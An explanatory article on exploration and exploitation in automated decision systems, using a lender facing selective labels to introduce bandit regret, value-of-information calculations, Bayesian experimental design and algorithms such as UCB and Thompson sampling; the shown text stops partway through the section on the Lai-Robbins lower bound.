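# Exploration and exploitation in automated decision systems: probes, counterfactual tests and experiments with a stated risk

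## Why a system that only uses what it knows stops learning

Many automated systems repeatedly make the same kind of choice, such as which advertisement to show, which price to offer, which drug to suggest or which applicant to accept. After each choice, the system usually observes the result of the action it took but learns nothing about the others. It can take the action that looks best on the data so far, or try a different one to find out how good it is. Researchers in statistics, economics and computer science call this the trade-off between exploration and exploitation. Hudja and Woods (2024), in *A Short Survey on Bandit Experiments*, illustrate it with a diner choosing between a favourite restaurant and one that has just opened. They note that feedback on every option, chosen or not, would remove the incentive to explore.

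### The lender who never hears about its refusals

Suppose a bank's software scores each loan applicant and approves those above a cut-off. The bank eventually learns whether the approved applicants repaid, but it has no repayment to observe for those it refused because it lent them nothing.

When the software mistakenly approves a loan, the default enters the bank's records and makes the next version of the model stricter, but a mistaken refusal leaves no record of the error. Suppose people who have recently changed jobs repay reliably but the software rates them poorly. The bank refuses them all, then trains the next model on repayment data that does not include them. It could repeat this for twenty years without finding evidence against its rule. The model's measured accuracy might look excellent throughout, because the bank can measure it only on the people it approved.

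Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017) gave this difficulty its usual name in *The Selective Labels Problem*. Their example is bail, where a court finds out whether a defendant fails to appear only if the judge released that defendant. Consumer credit has two such filters, as *Robust Design and Evaluation of Predictive Algorithms under Unobserved Confounding* (2022) notes, because a default can be observed only if the bank approved the applicant and the applicant accepted the terms. The problem still affects anyone who wants to replace human judgement with software. As D'Amour (2025) explains in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data available to evaluate the new system come from the decision system it is meant to improve.

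*Fair Decisions Despite Imperfect Predictions* (Kilbertus, Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2019) shows how much damage this can do by simulating a new bank with data on FICO scores, a common American credit score. The bank makes money if borrowers repay at least 70 percent of its loans. At first it lends only to people above a starting score. It then fits a logistic regression (a standard model that turns a score into a probability) to the repayments it has seen, and from then on approves everyone whose predicted chance of repaying exceeds 70 percent. The researchers varied the starting score from 500 to 800, on a scale that runs from 300 to 820, and drew 10,000 scores each time to rule out a shortage of data as the cause of poor results. Starting scores of 650 or more led to essentially useless lending rules, while more lenient starts could end close to the best possible rule.

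They also proved that if the bank starts out stricter than the best rule, and retraining never turns a refusal into an approval, the bank never reaches the best rule. The second condition is hard to meet. It holds for learning methods that change only in response to errors on their training data, once they make no such errors. But a real loan book contains many defaults that no model predicts, so retraining will probably move the boundary a little. Any movement into the refused group relies on extrapolation from people who did get loans, and *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) warns that such extrapolation will not necessarily be correct. The bank can't check it against its own data until it lends to some people in the refused group.

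Starting cautiously is arguably backwards. *Decision-Making Under Selective Labels* (2021) derives the best policy for a simplified lender that ignores differences between applicants and weighs the cost of learning against later gains. The optimal acceptance threshold starts lenient and becomes stricter as the lender observes more outcomes.

### The basic terms

A *bandit problem* is a repeated choice in which the decision maker sees only the outcome of the action it took. The name comes from a gambler choosing among slot machines, or one-armed bandits, so each available action is called an *arm*. A *reward* is the number that scores an outcome. Kilbertus and colleagues give their lender a reward of 0.3 for a repaid loan, −0.7 for a default, and 0 for a refusal.

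A *policy* is a rule that assigns each case an action, or a probability for each action. "Approve above 650" is a policy, and so is "approve above 650, and below that approve one applicant in fifty by lot". *Exploitation* means taking the action that seems best given current knowledge. *Exploration* means taking another action at least partly to learn from its outcome. The *baseline policy* is the established way of deciding, and the decision maker knows its performance well enough to compare other policies against it. For the bank, this might be the judgement of its loan officers before it adopted the software.

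*Regret* is the reward lost, summed over all decisions, by not always taking the best action. Slivkins (2019), in *Introduction to Multi-Armed Bandits*, defines it over $T$ decisions in a form equivalent to

$$R(T) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \left( \mu^* - \mu(a_t) \right),$$

where $a_t$ is the arm taken at decision $t$, $\mu(a)$ is the mean reward of arm $a$, and $\mu^*$ is the mean reward of the best arm. The formula uses means, so bad luck on a good arm adds nothing to regret. Where cases differ, as loan applicants do, $\mu^*$ becomes the best mean reward for the case at hand.

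In a group of applicants of whom 80 percent would repay, approving one has a mean reward of 0.8 × 0.3 − 0.2 × 0.7 = 0.1, and refusing has a reward of 0. Each refusal therefore adds 0.1 to the bank's regret. The bank cannot calculate this number without the repayment rate of people who never got a loan. It can compare its results with those of its baseline policy, and it may well beat that baseline every year while its regret keeps growing.

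The rate at which regret grows matters most. A system that keeps losing a fixed amount per decision has linear regret, which grows in proportion to $T$. If the system learns, regret grows more slowly, and the average loss per decision shrinks towards zero.

### A lock-in, worked through

The simplest policy that never explores on purpose is the *greedy* policy, which always takes the arm with the highest average so far. It can fail even with only two arms.

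Each arm gives a reward of 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. Arm A succeeds with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, but the system doesn't have these probabilities. It tries each arm once, then greedily chooses the arm with the higher average reward. With probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2, A succeeds and B fails, so A's average is 1, B's is 0, and the system chooses A. A will fail about half the time after that, but its first success keeps its average after $n$ trials at or above $1/n$, which is above zero. B's average stays at zero because the system never tries B again. The system therefore keeps choosing A, with an expected loss of 0.6 − 0.5 = 0.1 successes per decision, or 1,000 successes over 10,000 decisions.

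The figure of 0.2 is a lower bound on the chance of getting stuck, because the system can also get stuck after both arms fail on their first trial. That happens with probability 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.2. If the system then breaks ties with a fair coin, it keeps choosing whichever arm succeeds first, and that arm is A with probability 5/11. This adds about 0.09 to the total.

A longer warm-up helps but does not solve the problem. Suppose the system tries each arm five times before turning greedy. The probability that B fails all five times while A succeeds at least once is 0.4⁵ × (1 − 0.5⁵), or about 1 percent, and in that case the system never tries B again. The same thing can happen when B merely starts badly and A's average never falls low enough for the system to return to B.

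Slivkins, Xu and Zuo (2025), in *Greedy Algorithm for Structured Bandits*, explain in general terms when this happens. They define a decoy as an alternative set of mean rewards in which the arm the system is stuck on has the same mean as in reality but is the best arm. In the example above, a world where A succeeds half the time and B only 30 percent of the time is a decoy. A succeeds half the time in both this world and the real one, so a system that keeps taking A can't learn from the results which world it is in. For problems with finitely many possible reward patterns, they prove that if a decoy exists, the greedy algorithm's regret grows linearly for at least some initial data, and that if none exists, it grows only logarithmically.

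Prior knowledge can remove the decoy. If the system knew in advance that the two success rates add up to 1.1, learning that A succeeds 50 percent of the time would tell it that B succeeds 60 percent of the time, and the greedy policy would switch to B. Slivkins and colleagues attribute this success to the problem rather than to the greedy policy, because almost any sensible algorithm succeeds when there is no decoy.

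There is still a serious case for staying greedy. Exploration takes engineering effort to build, and it can be wasteful and risky for the person it falls on, while the benefit goes mostly to people who come later. The proven chance that greedy fails permanently may also be very small. Slivkins and colleagues acknowledge all of this and report that large experiments have given mixed results, with greedy sometimes doing well. Greedy also works in some problems where cases vary a lot and the reward depends linearly on their features, because the variety of cases provides some of the exploration.

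A bank's applicants certainly vary, but the theorem assumes that the model can represent the true pattern of rewards. The simulated bank of Kilbertus and colleagues failed, however much data it collected, because its model was imperfect. A lender that relies on its model instead of exploring assumes that the model holds for people it has never lent to, and it will not find out if that assumption is wrong.

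### Origins

Slivkins traces the study of bandits to a 1933 paper by Thompson and names medical trials as the original application, in which doctors wanted useful data on competing treatments while doing as little harm as possible to the patients. Robbins (1952), in *Some Aspects of the Sequential Design of Experiments*, posed the version with two coins of unknown bias and a dollar for each head. A player who picks a coin at random and sticks to it earns, in the worst case, an average of 50 cents less per toss than someone who knows the better coin. Staying with a coin after heads and switching after tails cuts that worst-case loss to about 17 cents in the long run. Robbins then gave a rule that brings the average loss down to zero for any pair of coins. The player uses the coin with the better average, except on a fixed list of tosses reserved for trying each coin whatever its record, and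 these tosses become rarer as play goes on. With such a list, the greedy system in the example would have gone back to B. Modern bandit algorithms refine the same idea, and the National Academy of Sciences (2024), in its memoir of Robbins, counts this work among the research areas he created.

### Probe, counterfactual test, experiment

A bank that suspects its cut-off is too strict can find out in three ways. People often call all three "testing", but they differ in cost and in what the bank can learn from them.

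A *probe* is a single action, or a small batch, taken to answer a specific question. The bank might lend to forty applicants with scores between 600 and 620, whom it now refuses, to learn whether people in that band repay often enough to be worth approving. Making only forty loans limits both the bank's exposure and its evidence. How the bank picks the forty also matters a great deal, because if a loan officer chooses the most promising applicants in the band, a good result is weak evidence about the rest.

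A *counterfactual test* estimates what another decision would have produced, using past records or a system whose outputs are not acted on, so it affects no new applicants. Suppose some of the bank's officers were lenient and others strict, and applicants were assigned to them roughly at random. The bank could then use the loans that only lenient officers approved to estimate how some of the applicants refused by strict officers would have repaid. *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) describes how researchers have used differences between judges in this way to study bail.

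The method cannot assess the kinds of applicants whom every officer refused. It is also less reliable if officers acted on things they never wrote down, such as an applicant's manner in the interview. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) shows that, to get a single number from such records, the analyst must assume that approval had nothing to do with the outcome among applicants with the same recorded features, and that every kind of applicant had a real chance of approval. When the decision maker saw more than the records contain, the paper derives only a range of possible values, and only for particular ways of scoring errors. Running the new software silently beside the old one does not solve this problem, because it shows whom the new software would approve but not whether those people would repay.

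An *experiment* is a planned set of trials whose assignment, analysis and stopping rule the experimenter fixes beforehand. For six months, the bank might approve a randomly chosen half of all applicants scored between 580 and 650, compare their repayments after two years with the 70 percent it needs, and halt early if defaults pass a set number. Random selection removes the officer's choice, which biases a careless probe. The stopping rule must be fixed in advance because, as Robbins explained in the same 1952 paper, an experimenter who applies an ordinary significance test after every observation and can stop at any time is sure to get a "significant" result eventually, even when there is no effect.

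The odds of approval need not be even. Kilbertus and colleagues show that a lender can learn the best policy from its own records as long as every kind of applicant has some chance of approval, and that a fixed routine, such as approving every $n$-th case, would also work. They regard full randomisation as unacceptable in practice, since in a bail court it would mean releasing defendants by coin toss. A small chance of approval exposes the bank to fewer bad loans, but it also yields fewer outcomes from these applicants, so the bank learns more slowly. Because the trial involves real money and borrowers, the bank should attach a *stated risk* to the plan, whichever chance it picks. A stated risk is a claim, made before the trial, about which harms may occur, how probable and how large they are, and on what assumptions.

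## What a single probe is worth

A bank that refuses a group of applicants expects to lose money by lending to them. A probe, in which the bank lends to some of them anyway, can therefore pay for itself only by changing the bank's later decisions. If the bank would keep refusing the group whatever the repayments showed, the repayment data would be worth nothing to it. A probe is worth making when the expected gain from changed decisions exceeds the probe's cost.

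### Perfect information and sample information

Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, turned this principle into a calculation. The decision maker lists the possible states of the world, $\theta$, and gives each a probability. This set of probabilities is the *prior*, because it comes before the experiment. Each action $a$ has a payoff $u(a,\theta)$ in each state. Someone who must act at once takes the action with the highest expected payoff, while someone who could learn the state first would take the best action for that state. The difference between what these two people can expect is the *expected value of perfect information*:

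$$\text{EVPI} = \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[\max_a u(a,\theta)\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

A real experiment $e$ yields only some outcome $z$, which the decision maker uses to revise the prior into a *posterior* by Bayes' theorem. The *expected value of sample information* is

$$\text{EVSI}(e) = \mathbb{E}_{z}\left[\max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta \mid z}\left[u(a,\theta)\right]\right] - \max_a \mathbb{E}_{\theta}\left[u(a,\theta)\right].$$

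An experiment's expected net gain is its expected value of sample information (EVSI) minus its expected cost. EVSI is never negative, since the decision maker can ignore the outcome, and it never exceeds the expected value of perfect information (EVPI). Raiffa and Schlaifer recommend computing EVPI first, because it is usually easy to compute and immediately rules out every experiment that costs more.

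The subtraction makes sense only if the loss from the trial and the later gain are in the same unit, which need not be money. Raiffa and Schlaifer describe a clinic director who is considering a new drug and measures both in patients cured. If the drug has unpleasant side effects, the director can ask how much higher its cure rate would have to be to justify adopting it, and deduct that margin.

### A hundred loans

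Suppose a bank now refuses a band of 10,000 applicants. With made-up payoffs, each loan would on average gain 2 if the band is sound and lose 1 if it is not. The bank puts the probability that the band is sound at 0.3, so lending to everyone is worth 0.3 × 2 − 0.7 × 1 = −0.1 per loan, and the bank refuses them all. With perfect information it would lend only if the band were sound, which is worth 0.3 × 2 × 10,000 = 6,000 in expectation, so no investigation of the band can be worth more than 6,000.

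Now suppose the bank lends to 100 of these applicants, chosen at random, at an expected cost of 10. When the loans end, the bank uses the repayments to judge the band, and its judgment is right 90 percent of the time in either state.

The verdict is "sound" with probability 0.34, the sum of 0.27 for a sound band correctly identified and 0.07 for an unsound band that happened to repay well. After this verdict, the probability that the band is sound is 0.27/0.34, or about 0.79, and lending is worth about 1.38 per loan. After the opposite verdict, the probability falls to about 0.05 and the bank keeps refusing. Averaged over both verdicts, acting on the probe yields 0.27 × 2 − 0.07 × 1 = 0.47 per applicant, or 4,653 over the remaining 9,900 people. Subtracting the cost of the probe leaves 4,643.

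The main danger is not visible in this average. If the band is unsound, the 100 loans lose 100 on average. But there is a 0.07 probability that the band is unsound and the verdict is still favourable, in which case the bank lends to everyone else and loses 9,900. A favourable verdict has about a one in five chance of being wrong. Limiting the size of the probe does not limit this loss, so the stated risk has to cover the decision that follows as well as the trial.

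After a favourable verdict, the bank could run a second probe by lending to another 100 people, and open the band only if their repayments also look sound. If the two verdicts err independently, this lowers the chance of adopting a bad rule from 7 percent to 0.7 percent and raises the expected net gain slightly, to 4,731. But independence is a strong assumption. If the first hundred repaid because the economy was booming, the second hundred probably will too. The delay also costs the bank money if applicants go elsewhere, though waiting would have a value of its own before a step the bank could not undo.

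The opposite mistake, in which the band is sound but the probe goes badly, has probability 0.03. The bank then forgoes 19,800 and never finds out. The two mistakes together cost 1,287 in expectation after a single probe, so a better probe could add at most that much. Raiffa and Schlaifer use the same reasoning to bound sample size. It is never worth spending more on extra sampling than the loss still expected from choosing wrongly.

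### A shorter future or a weaker probe

The probe is valuable mainly because thousands of later applicants benefit from the answer. With $N$ applicants in all, the net gain is 0.47 × ($N$ − 100) − 10, which is negative for fewer than 122 applicants. Real probes also have fixed costs. If designing and monitoring this one costs another 500, the bank needs nearly 1,100 later applicants to break even instead of 22. Only applicants who arrive while the answer still holds count toward that number, so a bank that expects its market to change within a year should count only the applicants it will see in that year.

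The probe is also worth running only above a certain accuracy. If the verdict is right with probability $q$ in either state, lending on a favourable verdict yields $1.3q - 0.7$ per remaining applicant. At 60 percent accuracy, the probe still nets 782. At 53 percent, a favourable verdict raises the probability of a sound band only from 0.30 to about 0.33, just short of the one-third at which lending breaks even. The bank would refuse whatever the verdict, so the 10 spent on the probe would be wasted.

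### Choosing for knowledge

A verdict that is right 53 percent of the time does carry a little information, and a scientist with no loans to make might still want it. Lindley (1956), in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment*, considered experiments whose purpose is to gain knowledge about the world and not to reach decisions. He proposed choosing the experiment that is expected to remove the most uncertainty. This is the basis of *Bayesian experimental design*. For a design $\xi$ with outcome $y$, the *expected information gain* is

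$$\text{EIG}(\xi) = \mathbb{E}_{y \mid \xi}\left[ H(\theta) - H(\theta \mid y, \xi) \right], \qquad H(\theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log p(\theta).$$

Here $H$ is Shannon's entropy, which measures uncertainty. It is zero when one state is certain and, with base-2 logarithms, one bit for a fair coin. The lender's prior has an entropy of 0.88 bits, and the 90 percent probe removes 0.46 bits of that on average.

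Rainforth, Foster and colleagues (2023) point out in *Modern Bayesian Experimental Design* that the same quantity measures how much better one could predict the outcome if one knew $\theta$. A good experiment therefore has an outcome that is hard to predict now but would be much easier to predict if $\theta$ were known. Pure noise is also hard to predict, but knowing $\theta$ would not help, so a noisy experiment scores badly.

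The experimenter can fix all the designs in advance or recompute the criterion after each result. Rainforth and colleagues find that recomputing is usually more effective. It can take a lot of computing, because the computer has to average over outcomes that have not happened and work out what the experimenter would believe after each one. With the standard simulation method, a thousandfold increase in computing typically cuts the mean squared error of the estimate by a factor of only about a hundred. Much of their review covers ways to reduce the computing needed.

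Information gain and decision value can rank two probes differently, even when both concern the same unknown. Suppose the bank could replace its probe with one that never approves an unsound band but misses a quarter of the sound ones. The new probe removes more uncertainty, 0.53 bits against 0.46. But its expected profit per remaining applicant is only 0.3 × 0.75 × 2 = 0.45, against 0.47 for the old probe, so a lender who cares about expected profit should keep the old one. A lender who could not survive a loss of 9,900 might well prefer the new probe, but to avoid that loss rather than to gain more information.

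The disagreement is worse when $\theta$ is badly chosen. If the bank also has no idea whether these borrowers would rather pay at the start or the end of the month, a survey could give it a full bit of information by settling that question. This is more than the bank could learn about whether the band is sound, even though no lending decision depends on the answer.

According to *Optimal experimental design* (2024), Lindley's original argument did not rest on decision theory, and Bernardo supplied a decision-theoretic justification in 1979. *Maximin Robust Bayesian Experimental Design* (2026) describes this connection as a forecasting problem, in which the experimenter announces probabilities for $\theta$ and receives a score equal to the logarithm of the probability given to the true value. Expected information gain is then the EVSI of someone whose only decision is what forecast to issue.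 That describes some scientists fairly well, but a bank earns its money from loans rather than from the accuracy of its forecasts.

### Choosing tests for autonomous systems

*SEED-SET* (Parashar, Li and colleagues, 2026) combines a search for information with a search for particular kinds of result. It tests autonomous systems against ethical criteria with a limited simulation budget. The method fits two Gaussian processes, statistical models that predict a value for an untried input and the uncertainty of that prediction. One predicts measurable results of a scenario, such as fire damage. The other predicts how highly a stakeholder would rate those results, and it learns from comparisons between pairs of scenarios. GPT-4o, a language model, made these comparisons in place of people, following a written criterion.

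The method picks the next pair of scenarios by maximising the sum of the expected information about the measurable results, the expected information about the ratings, and the predicted rating. Including the predicted rating steers testing towards the kind of scenario the stakeholder cares about.

Parashar and colleagues tried this on standard model power grids, where a scenario specified which sites got local power sources and how much reactive power each could supply. GPT-4o's instructions put service to rural and under-served areas first and low cost second. They also simulated a drone that searches a neighbourhood for fire and decides whether to spray retardant. There the instructions favoured scenarios with high chemical damage and a high risk of the fire spreading. Only 9 of the 30 scenario parameters affected the outcome, and the method had no information about which ones.

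With five runs per experiment, the method found higher-scoring scenarios than random sampling and the other rival methods. Parashar and colleagues report up to twice as many optimal test cases and 1.25 times the coverage of the space of scenarios. When they removed parts of the sum in the drone study, choosing for information alone did worse than choosing for predicted rating alone. The full sum did best, though they describe its gain over rating alone as incremental. For a tester looking for a particular kind of scenario, most of the benefit therefore came from choosing by predicted rating.

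I would not lean hard on the size of these gains.

The researchers ranked the methods with hand-written formulas meant to match GPT-4o's instructions, and they checked that the grid formula roughly agreed with GPT-4o's own rankings. They also write that one rival method optimised quickly and efficiently at a different setting from the one in their main comparison. Their sum has no term for harm done by the test itself, because the fires were simulated and could not hurt anyone, so anyone using it to choose trials on a real grid would have to add one.

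### When every action is also a probe

Unlike the bank, which can keep its probe separate from its ordinary lending, the controller of a machine often cannot separate probing from normal operation, because each adjustment both moves the machine and reveals how it responds. Alexander Feldbaum named this problem *dual control* in 1960. A driver in an unfamiliar car faces a mild version of it when trying to reach a destination while also learning how sharply the car brakes.

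Suppose an industrial oven is 10 degrees too cold. The controller's best estimate is that each extra unit of fuel adds 1 degree, but the estimate has a variance of 1. If the controller adds $u$ units, the part of the expected squared error that depends on $u$ is

$$(10 - u)^2 + u^2,$$

where the second term comes from the uncertainty about the fuel's effect. The sum is smallest at $u = 5$. A controller that was certain of the estimate would add 10.

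The cautious controller halves the input, so it also learns less from the result. If random disturbances have a standard deviation of 5 degrees and all the errors follow normal distributions, adding 5 units cuts the variance of the estimate from 1 to 0.5, while adding 10 cuts it to 0.2. A controller that plans only one step ahead ignores this difference. If it has many more adjustments to make, adding more than 5 units now may improve later control. Once the oven reaches its target, the cautious controller stops adjusting the fuel and learns nothing more about its effect, much as the greedy system in the two-arm example never went back to arm B. A dual controller may therefore add small deliberate disturbances, known as a probing signal, and accept slightly worse control for a while.

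Feldbaum showed that dynamic programming can in principle find the best balance between exploration and exploitation. The method works backwards from the last step and scores each input by its immediate effect and by the knowledge it provides for later steps. It must do this for every state of knowledge the controller might reach, which is often impractical. Some bandit problems can be solved exactly with less computation by using the Gittins index, but engineers mostly use approximations.

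### Where does the 0.3 come from?

All these calculations need a prior, and a critic can fairly say that the bank made up its prior. Raiffa and Schlaifer replied that decision makers weigh the possible states anyway, and that writing the weights down makes their decisions less arbitrary. They complained that statisticians treated .05 and .95 with "superstitious awe". They argued that a responsible person's judgements usually rest on substantial objective evidence.

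That last argument is weak for the bank, which has never lent to anyone in the band. Its figure of 0.3 probably comes from extrapolation or a loan officer's hunch. But doing without a prior doesn't remove the guesswork. Rainforth and colleagues explain that the usual non-Bayesian design criteria depend, except in special cases, on the true value of the quantity the experiment is meant to measure. The designer must then simplify the model, plug in a guess or a worst case, or average over a prior anyway.

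A more practical reply is to vary the prior and see whether the decision changes. The table shows the results for the single probe of 100 loans, with everything else unchanged.

| Probability that the band is sound | Without a probe | Net gain from the probe | Chance that a favourable verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | refuse all | −85 | 68% |
| 0.1 | refuse all | 821 | 50% |
| 0.3 | refuse all | 4,643 | 21% |
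| 0.5 | lend to all | 3,465 | 10% |
| 0.7 | lend to all | 1,287 | 5% |
| 0.9 | lend to all | 0 | 1% |

The probe is worth making for any prior between about 0.06 and 0.82, so people who disagree widely about the band can still agree to test it. They will differ in how far they trust the result. Someone who started at 0.1 should consider a favourable verdict no more likely to be right than wrong, and so has good reason to ask for a second probe.

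The 90 percent accuracy also needs checking. Suppose the bank makes its 100 loans in a boom, when an unsound band passes half the time instead of one time in ten. Acting on the verdict still yields 0.54 − 0.35 = 0.19 per remaining applicant, so the probe still looks worthwhile on average. But the chance of adopting a bad rule is now 35 percent, five times what the bank believed. Rainforth and colleagues concede that how well Bayesian design works depends on how closely its model matches reality, and that simpler rules of thumb can be better when nobody can build an accurate model.

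A designer can also work with a range of priors from the start and choose the *maximin* design, the one with the best worst-case expected result over that range. If the bank accepts any prior from 0.1 to 0.5, refusing everyone always earns 0, lending to everyone has an expected loss of up to 7,000, and the probe has an expected gain of at least 821, so the probe is the maximin design. If the bank widens the range to include 0.05, every plan that uses this probe has an expected loss in the worst case, so the maximin design is to refuse everyone and test nothing. The result therefore depends on the choice of range as much as it did on the choice of prior.

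## Rules for repeated exploration, with and without chance

The bank in the last example had to decide about one probe, but a website that shows each visitor one of two page designs makes a similar decision thousands of times a day. Working out the value of every possible sequence of trials would take far too long, so bandit algorithms use a simple rule to choose the next arm. Researchers judge a rule mainly by how its regret grows with the number of decisions $T$, the number of arms $K$, and each arm's *gap*, $\Delta(a) = \mu^* - \mu(a)$, which is how far the arm's mean reward is below the best arm's.

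The two arms that trapped the greedy policy make a convenient test. Arm A succeeds with probability 0.5 and arm B with probability 0.6, so A has a gap of 0.1.

### Trials on a fixed schedule

*Explore-then-commit* tries each arm $N$ times, then for every remaining round takes the arm with the highest average reward from those trials. A bank follows this rule if it runs a six-month lending experiment and then fixes its cut-off permanently. The table gives approximate results for arms A and B over 10,000 decisions.

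| Trials per arm | Chance of committing to A | Expected regret |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 24% | 239 |
| 100 | 8% | 85 |
| 300 | 0.7% | 36 |
| 1,000 | almost 0 | 100 |

Most of the regret comes from committing to the wrong arm when there are few trials, and from the trials themselves when there are many. About 300 trials per arm works well here only because the gap is 0.1, and the system starts without that value.

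Slivkins shows how to choose $N$ without knowing the gap. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality implies that each arm's average after $N$ trials is almost certainly within $r = \sqrt{2 \log T / N}$ of its true mean. If the rule commits to the worse of two arms, that arm is therefore at most $2r$ worse than the other, so the total regret is at most about $N + 2rT$. The first term grows with $N$ and the second shrinks. They balance when $N$ is about $T^{2/3} (\log T)^{1/3}$, and the regret is then of the same order. For 10,000 decisions, $N$ is about 970 trials per arm, and the regret in the example is about 97.

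*Epsilon-greedy* spreads its trials over time. At each decision it picks an arm uniformly at random with probability $\varepsilon$, and otherwise picks the arm with the highest average so far. If $\varepsilon$ stays at 0.1, half of the random picks land on A, so the system loses at least 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.005 successes per decision for as long as it runs. Regret then grows linearly, as *Online Learning* (2018) points out, so $\varepsilon$ has to fall over time. Slivkins gives a schedule in which $\varepsilon$ falls roughly as $t^{-1/3}$, where $t$ counts the decisions so far, and regret grows roughly as $t^{2/3}$. *Online Learning* describes a faster schedule with only logarithmic regret, but it requires the user to supply a number no larger than the smallest gap.

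Under both rules, exploration does not depend on the results so far. Epsilon-greedy gives an arm that has failed 500 times in a row the same share of random trials as any other arm. *Can large language models explore in-context?* (2024) notes that when $\varepsilon$ is fixed at the best level for the worst case, regret does not improve on easier problems, where one arm is obviously better.

### Upper confidence bounds

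*Upper confidence bound* (UCB) algorithms explore more where the data leave more doubt. The best-known version, UCB1, tries each arm once and then always takes the arm with the highest index,

$$\text{UCB}_t(a) = \bar{\mu}_t(a) + \sqrt{\frac{2 \ln t}{n_t(a)}},$$

where $\bar{\mu}_t(a)$ is the arm's average so far and $n_t(a)$ is the number of times the system has tried it. An arm can have a high index because it has done well or because the system has hardly tried it.

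Suppose A's first three trials would give a success, a failure and a success, and B's would give a failure and two successes. After the first two rounds, A has one success and B has one failure, which is where the greedy policy got stuck. UCB1 continues as follows.

| Round | Index of A | Index of B | Arm taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 1.00 + 1.48 = 2.48 | 0.00 + 1.48 = 1.48 | A | failure |
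| 4 | 0.50 + 1.18 = 1.68 | 0.00 + 1.67 = 1.67 | A | success |
| 5 | 0.67 + 1.04 = 1.70 | 0.00 + 1.79 = 1.79 | B | success |
| 6 | 0.67 + 1.09 = 1.76 | 0.50 + 1.34 = 1.84 | B | success |

B's average stays at zero until round 5, but its bonus grows because $t$ rises while B's trial count does not. Eventually the bonus outweighs A's better record. The indices are far too high as estimates of a success rate, which cannot exceed 1, but the rule uses only their order.

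The regret bound follows from a short argument, which is simplest if the bonus uses $\ln T$ in place of $\ln t$. Suppose every arm's average is within its bonus of the true mean, which is very likely. Then the best arm's index is at least $\mu^*$, and the index of the arm taken is at least as high as that. But the index of the arm taken is also at most its own true mean plus twice its bonus. Its gap is therefore at most twice its bonus, which rearranges to

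$$n_T(a) \le \frac{8 \ln T}{\Delta(a)^2}.$$

Multiplying the limit on trials by the gap $\Delta(a)$ gives a regret of at most about $8 \ln T / \Delta(a)$ from each inferior arm. For arm A, the limit is about 11,000 trials in a million decisions, or roughly 1 percent. In 10,000 decisions it is about 7,400 trials, or 74 percent, which is too high to be reassuring.

Practitioners often shrink the bonus for this reason. The theory calls for a numerator that grows with $\log T$, but *Can large language models explore in-context?* uses $\sqrt{1/n_t(a)}$ because the smaller bonus has performed well in earlier experiments.

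The logarithmic bound becomes useless when gaps are very small, but Slivkins shows that UCB1's regret is at most of order $\sqrt{KT \log T}$ whatever the gaps. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) gives $\sqrt{KT}$ as the best possible worst-case rate, so UCB1 comes close to it. Explore-then-commit cannot come as close, because any rule that fixes its trials in advance and then relies only on their results has a worst-case regret of at least order $T^{2/3}$.

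### Thompson sampling

*Thompson sampling* starts with a prior for each arm's mean reward and updates it after every result. At each decision it draws one value at random from each arm's posterior and takes the arm with the highest draw:

$$\tilde{\mu}_t(a) \sim p(\mu(a) \mid \text{results so far}), \qquad a_t = \arg\max_a \tilde{\mu}_t(a).$$

The probability of taking an arm therefore equals the posterior probability that it is the best. If every success rate is equally likely at the start, the posterior after $s$ successes and $f$ failures is a Beta distribution with parameters $s+1$ and $f+1$. Most statistical software can sample from this distribution directly.

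The next table uses the same two opening results and the same list of outcomes for each arm. The draws shown are one possible set.

| Round | Probability of taking B | Draw for A | Draw for B | Arm taken | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.17 | 0.70 | 0.35 | A | failure |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.41 | 0.52 | B | success |
| 5 | 0.50 | 0.63 | 0.48 | A | success |
| 6 | 0.37 | 0.55 | 0.66 | B | success |

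After B fails once, the system still has a one in six chance of choosing it. That chance rises when A fails in round 3, falls when A succeeds in round 5, and never reaches zero. A different prior would change these probabilities, and a confident but mistaken prior could keep the system from trying a good arm for a long time.

### The Gittins index

The rules so far treat a reward in ten years as equal to a reward today. John Gittins solved a version in which later rewards count for less, so that a reward $t$ steps ahead has weight $\gamma^t$ for some $\gamma$ below 1. Each arm has its own prior, and its index is

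$$G(a) = \sup_{\tau \ge 1} \frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t r_t\right]}{\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\tau-1} \gamma^t\right]},$$

where $r_t$ is the reward from the arm's trial at step $t$ and $\tau$ is a plan for when to give the arm up. The index is the best average reward that any such plan can achieve, with both reward and time discounted.

Suppose an arm either always succeeds or always fails, with equal probability, and $\gamma$ is 0.9. The best plan is to try it once and keep it only if it succeeds. An arm kept forever has a discounted time of 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10, so the plan's expected reward is 0.5 × 10 = 5 and its expected discounted time is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 1 = 5.5. The index is 5/5.5, or about 0.91. Although the arm's expected success rate is only 50 percent, it is worth trying before an arm known to succeed 90 percent of the time.

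Always taking the arm with the highest index maximises expected discounted reward. This splits one problem with $K$ arms into $K$ separate calculations, so it needs much less computing than general dynamic programming. But the result requires the arms to be independent and to stay unchanged when not taken. Because discounting gives little weight to distant rewards, the optimal policy can also permanently abandon the better arm after some unlucky results, and its undiscounted regret then grows linearly.

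### Why inferior arms need trials forever

Could a better rule stop exploring once it is sure? In 1985 Tze Leung Lai and Herbert Robbins proved that a rule cannot do this and still do well everywhere. Their bound applies to any rule whose expected regret grows more slowly than every power $T^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha > 0$, in every environment of a given class. For arms that succeed or fail, such a rule satisfies

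$$\liminf_{T \to \infty} \frac{\mathbb{E}[R(T)]}{\ln T} \ge \sum_{a:\, \Delta(a) > 0} \frac{\Delta(a)}{\text{KL}(\mu(a), \mu^*)},$$

$$\text{KL}(p,q) = p \ln\frac{p}{q} + (1-p) \ln\frac{1-p}{1-q}.$$

The quantity $\text{KL}(p,q)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how quickly results from an arm with success rate $p$ reveal that its rate is not $q$.

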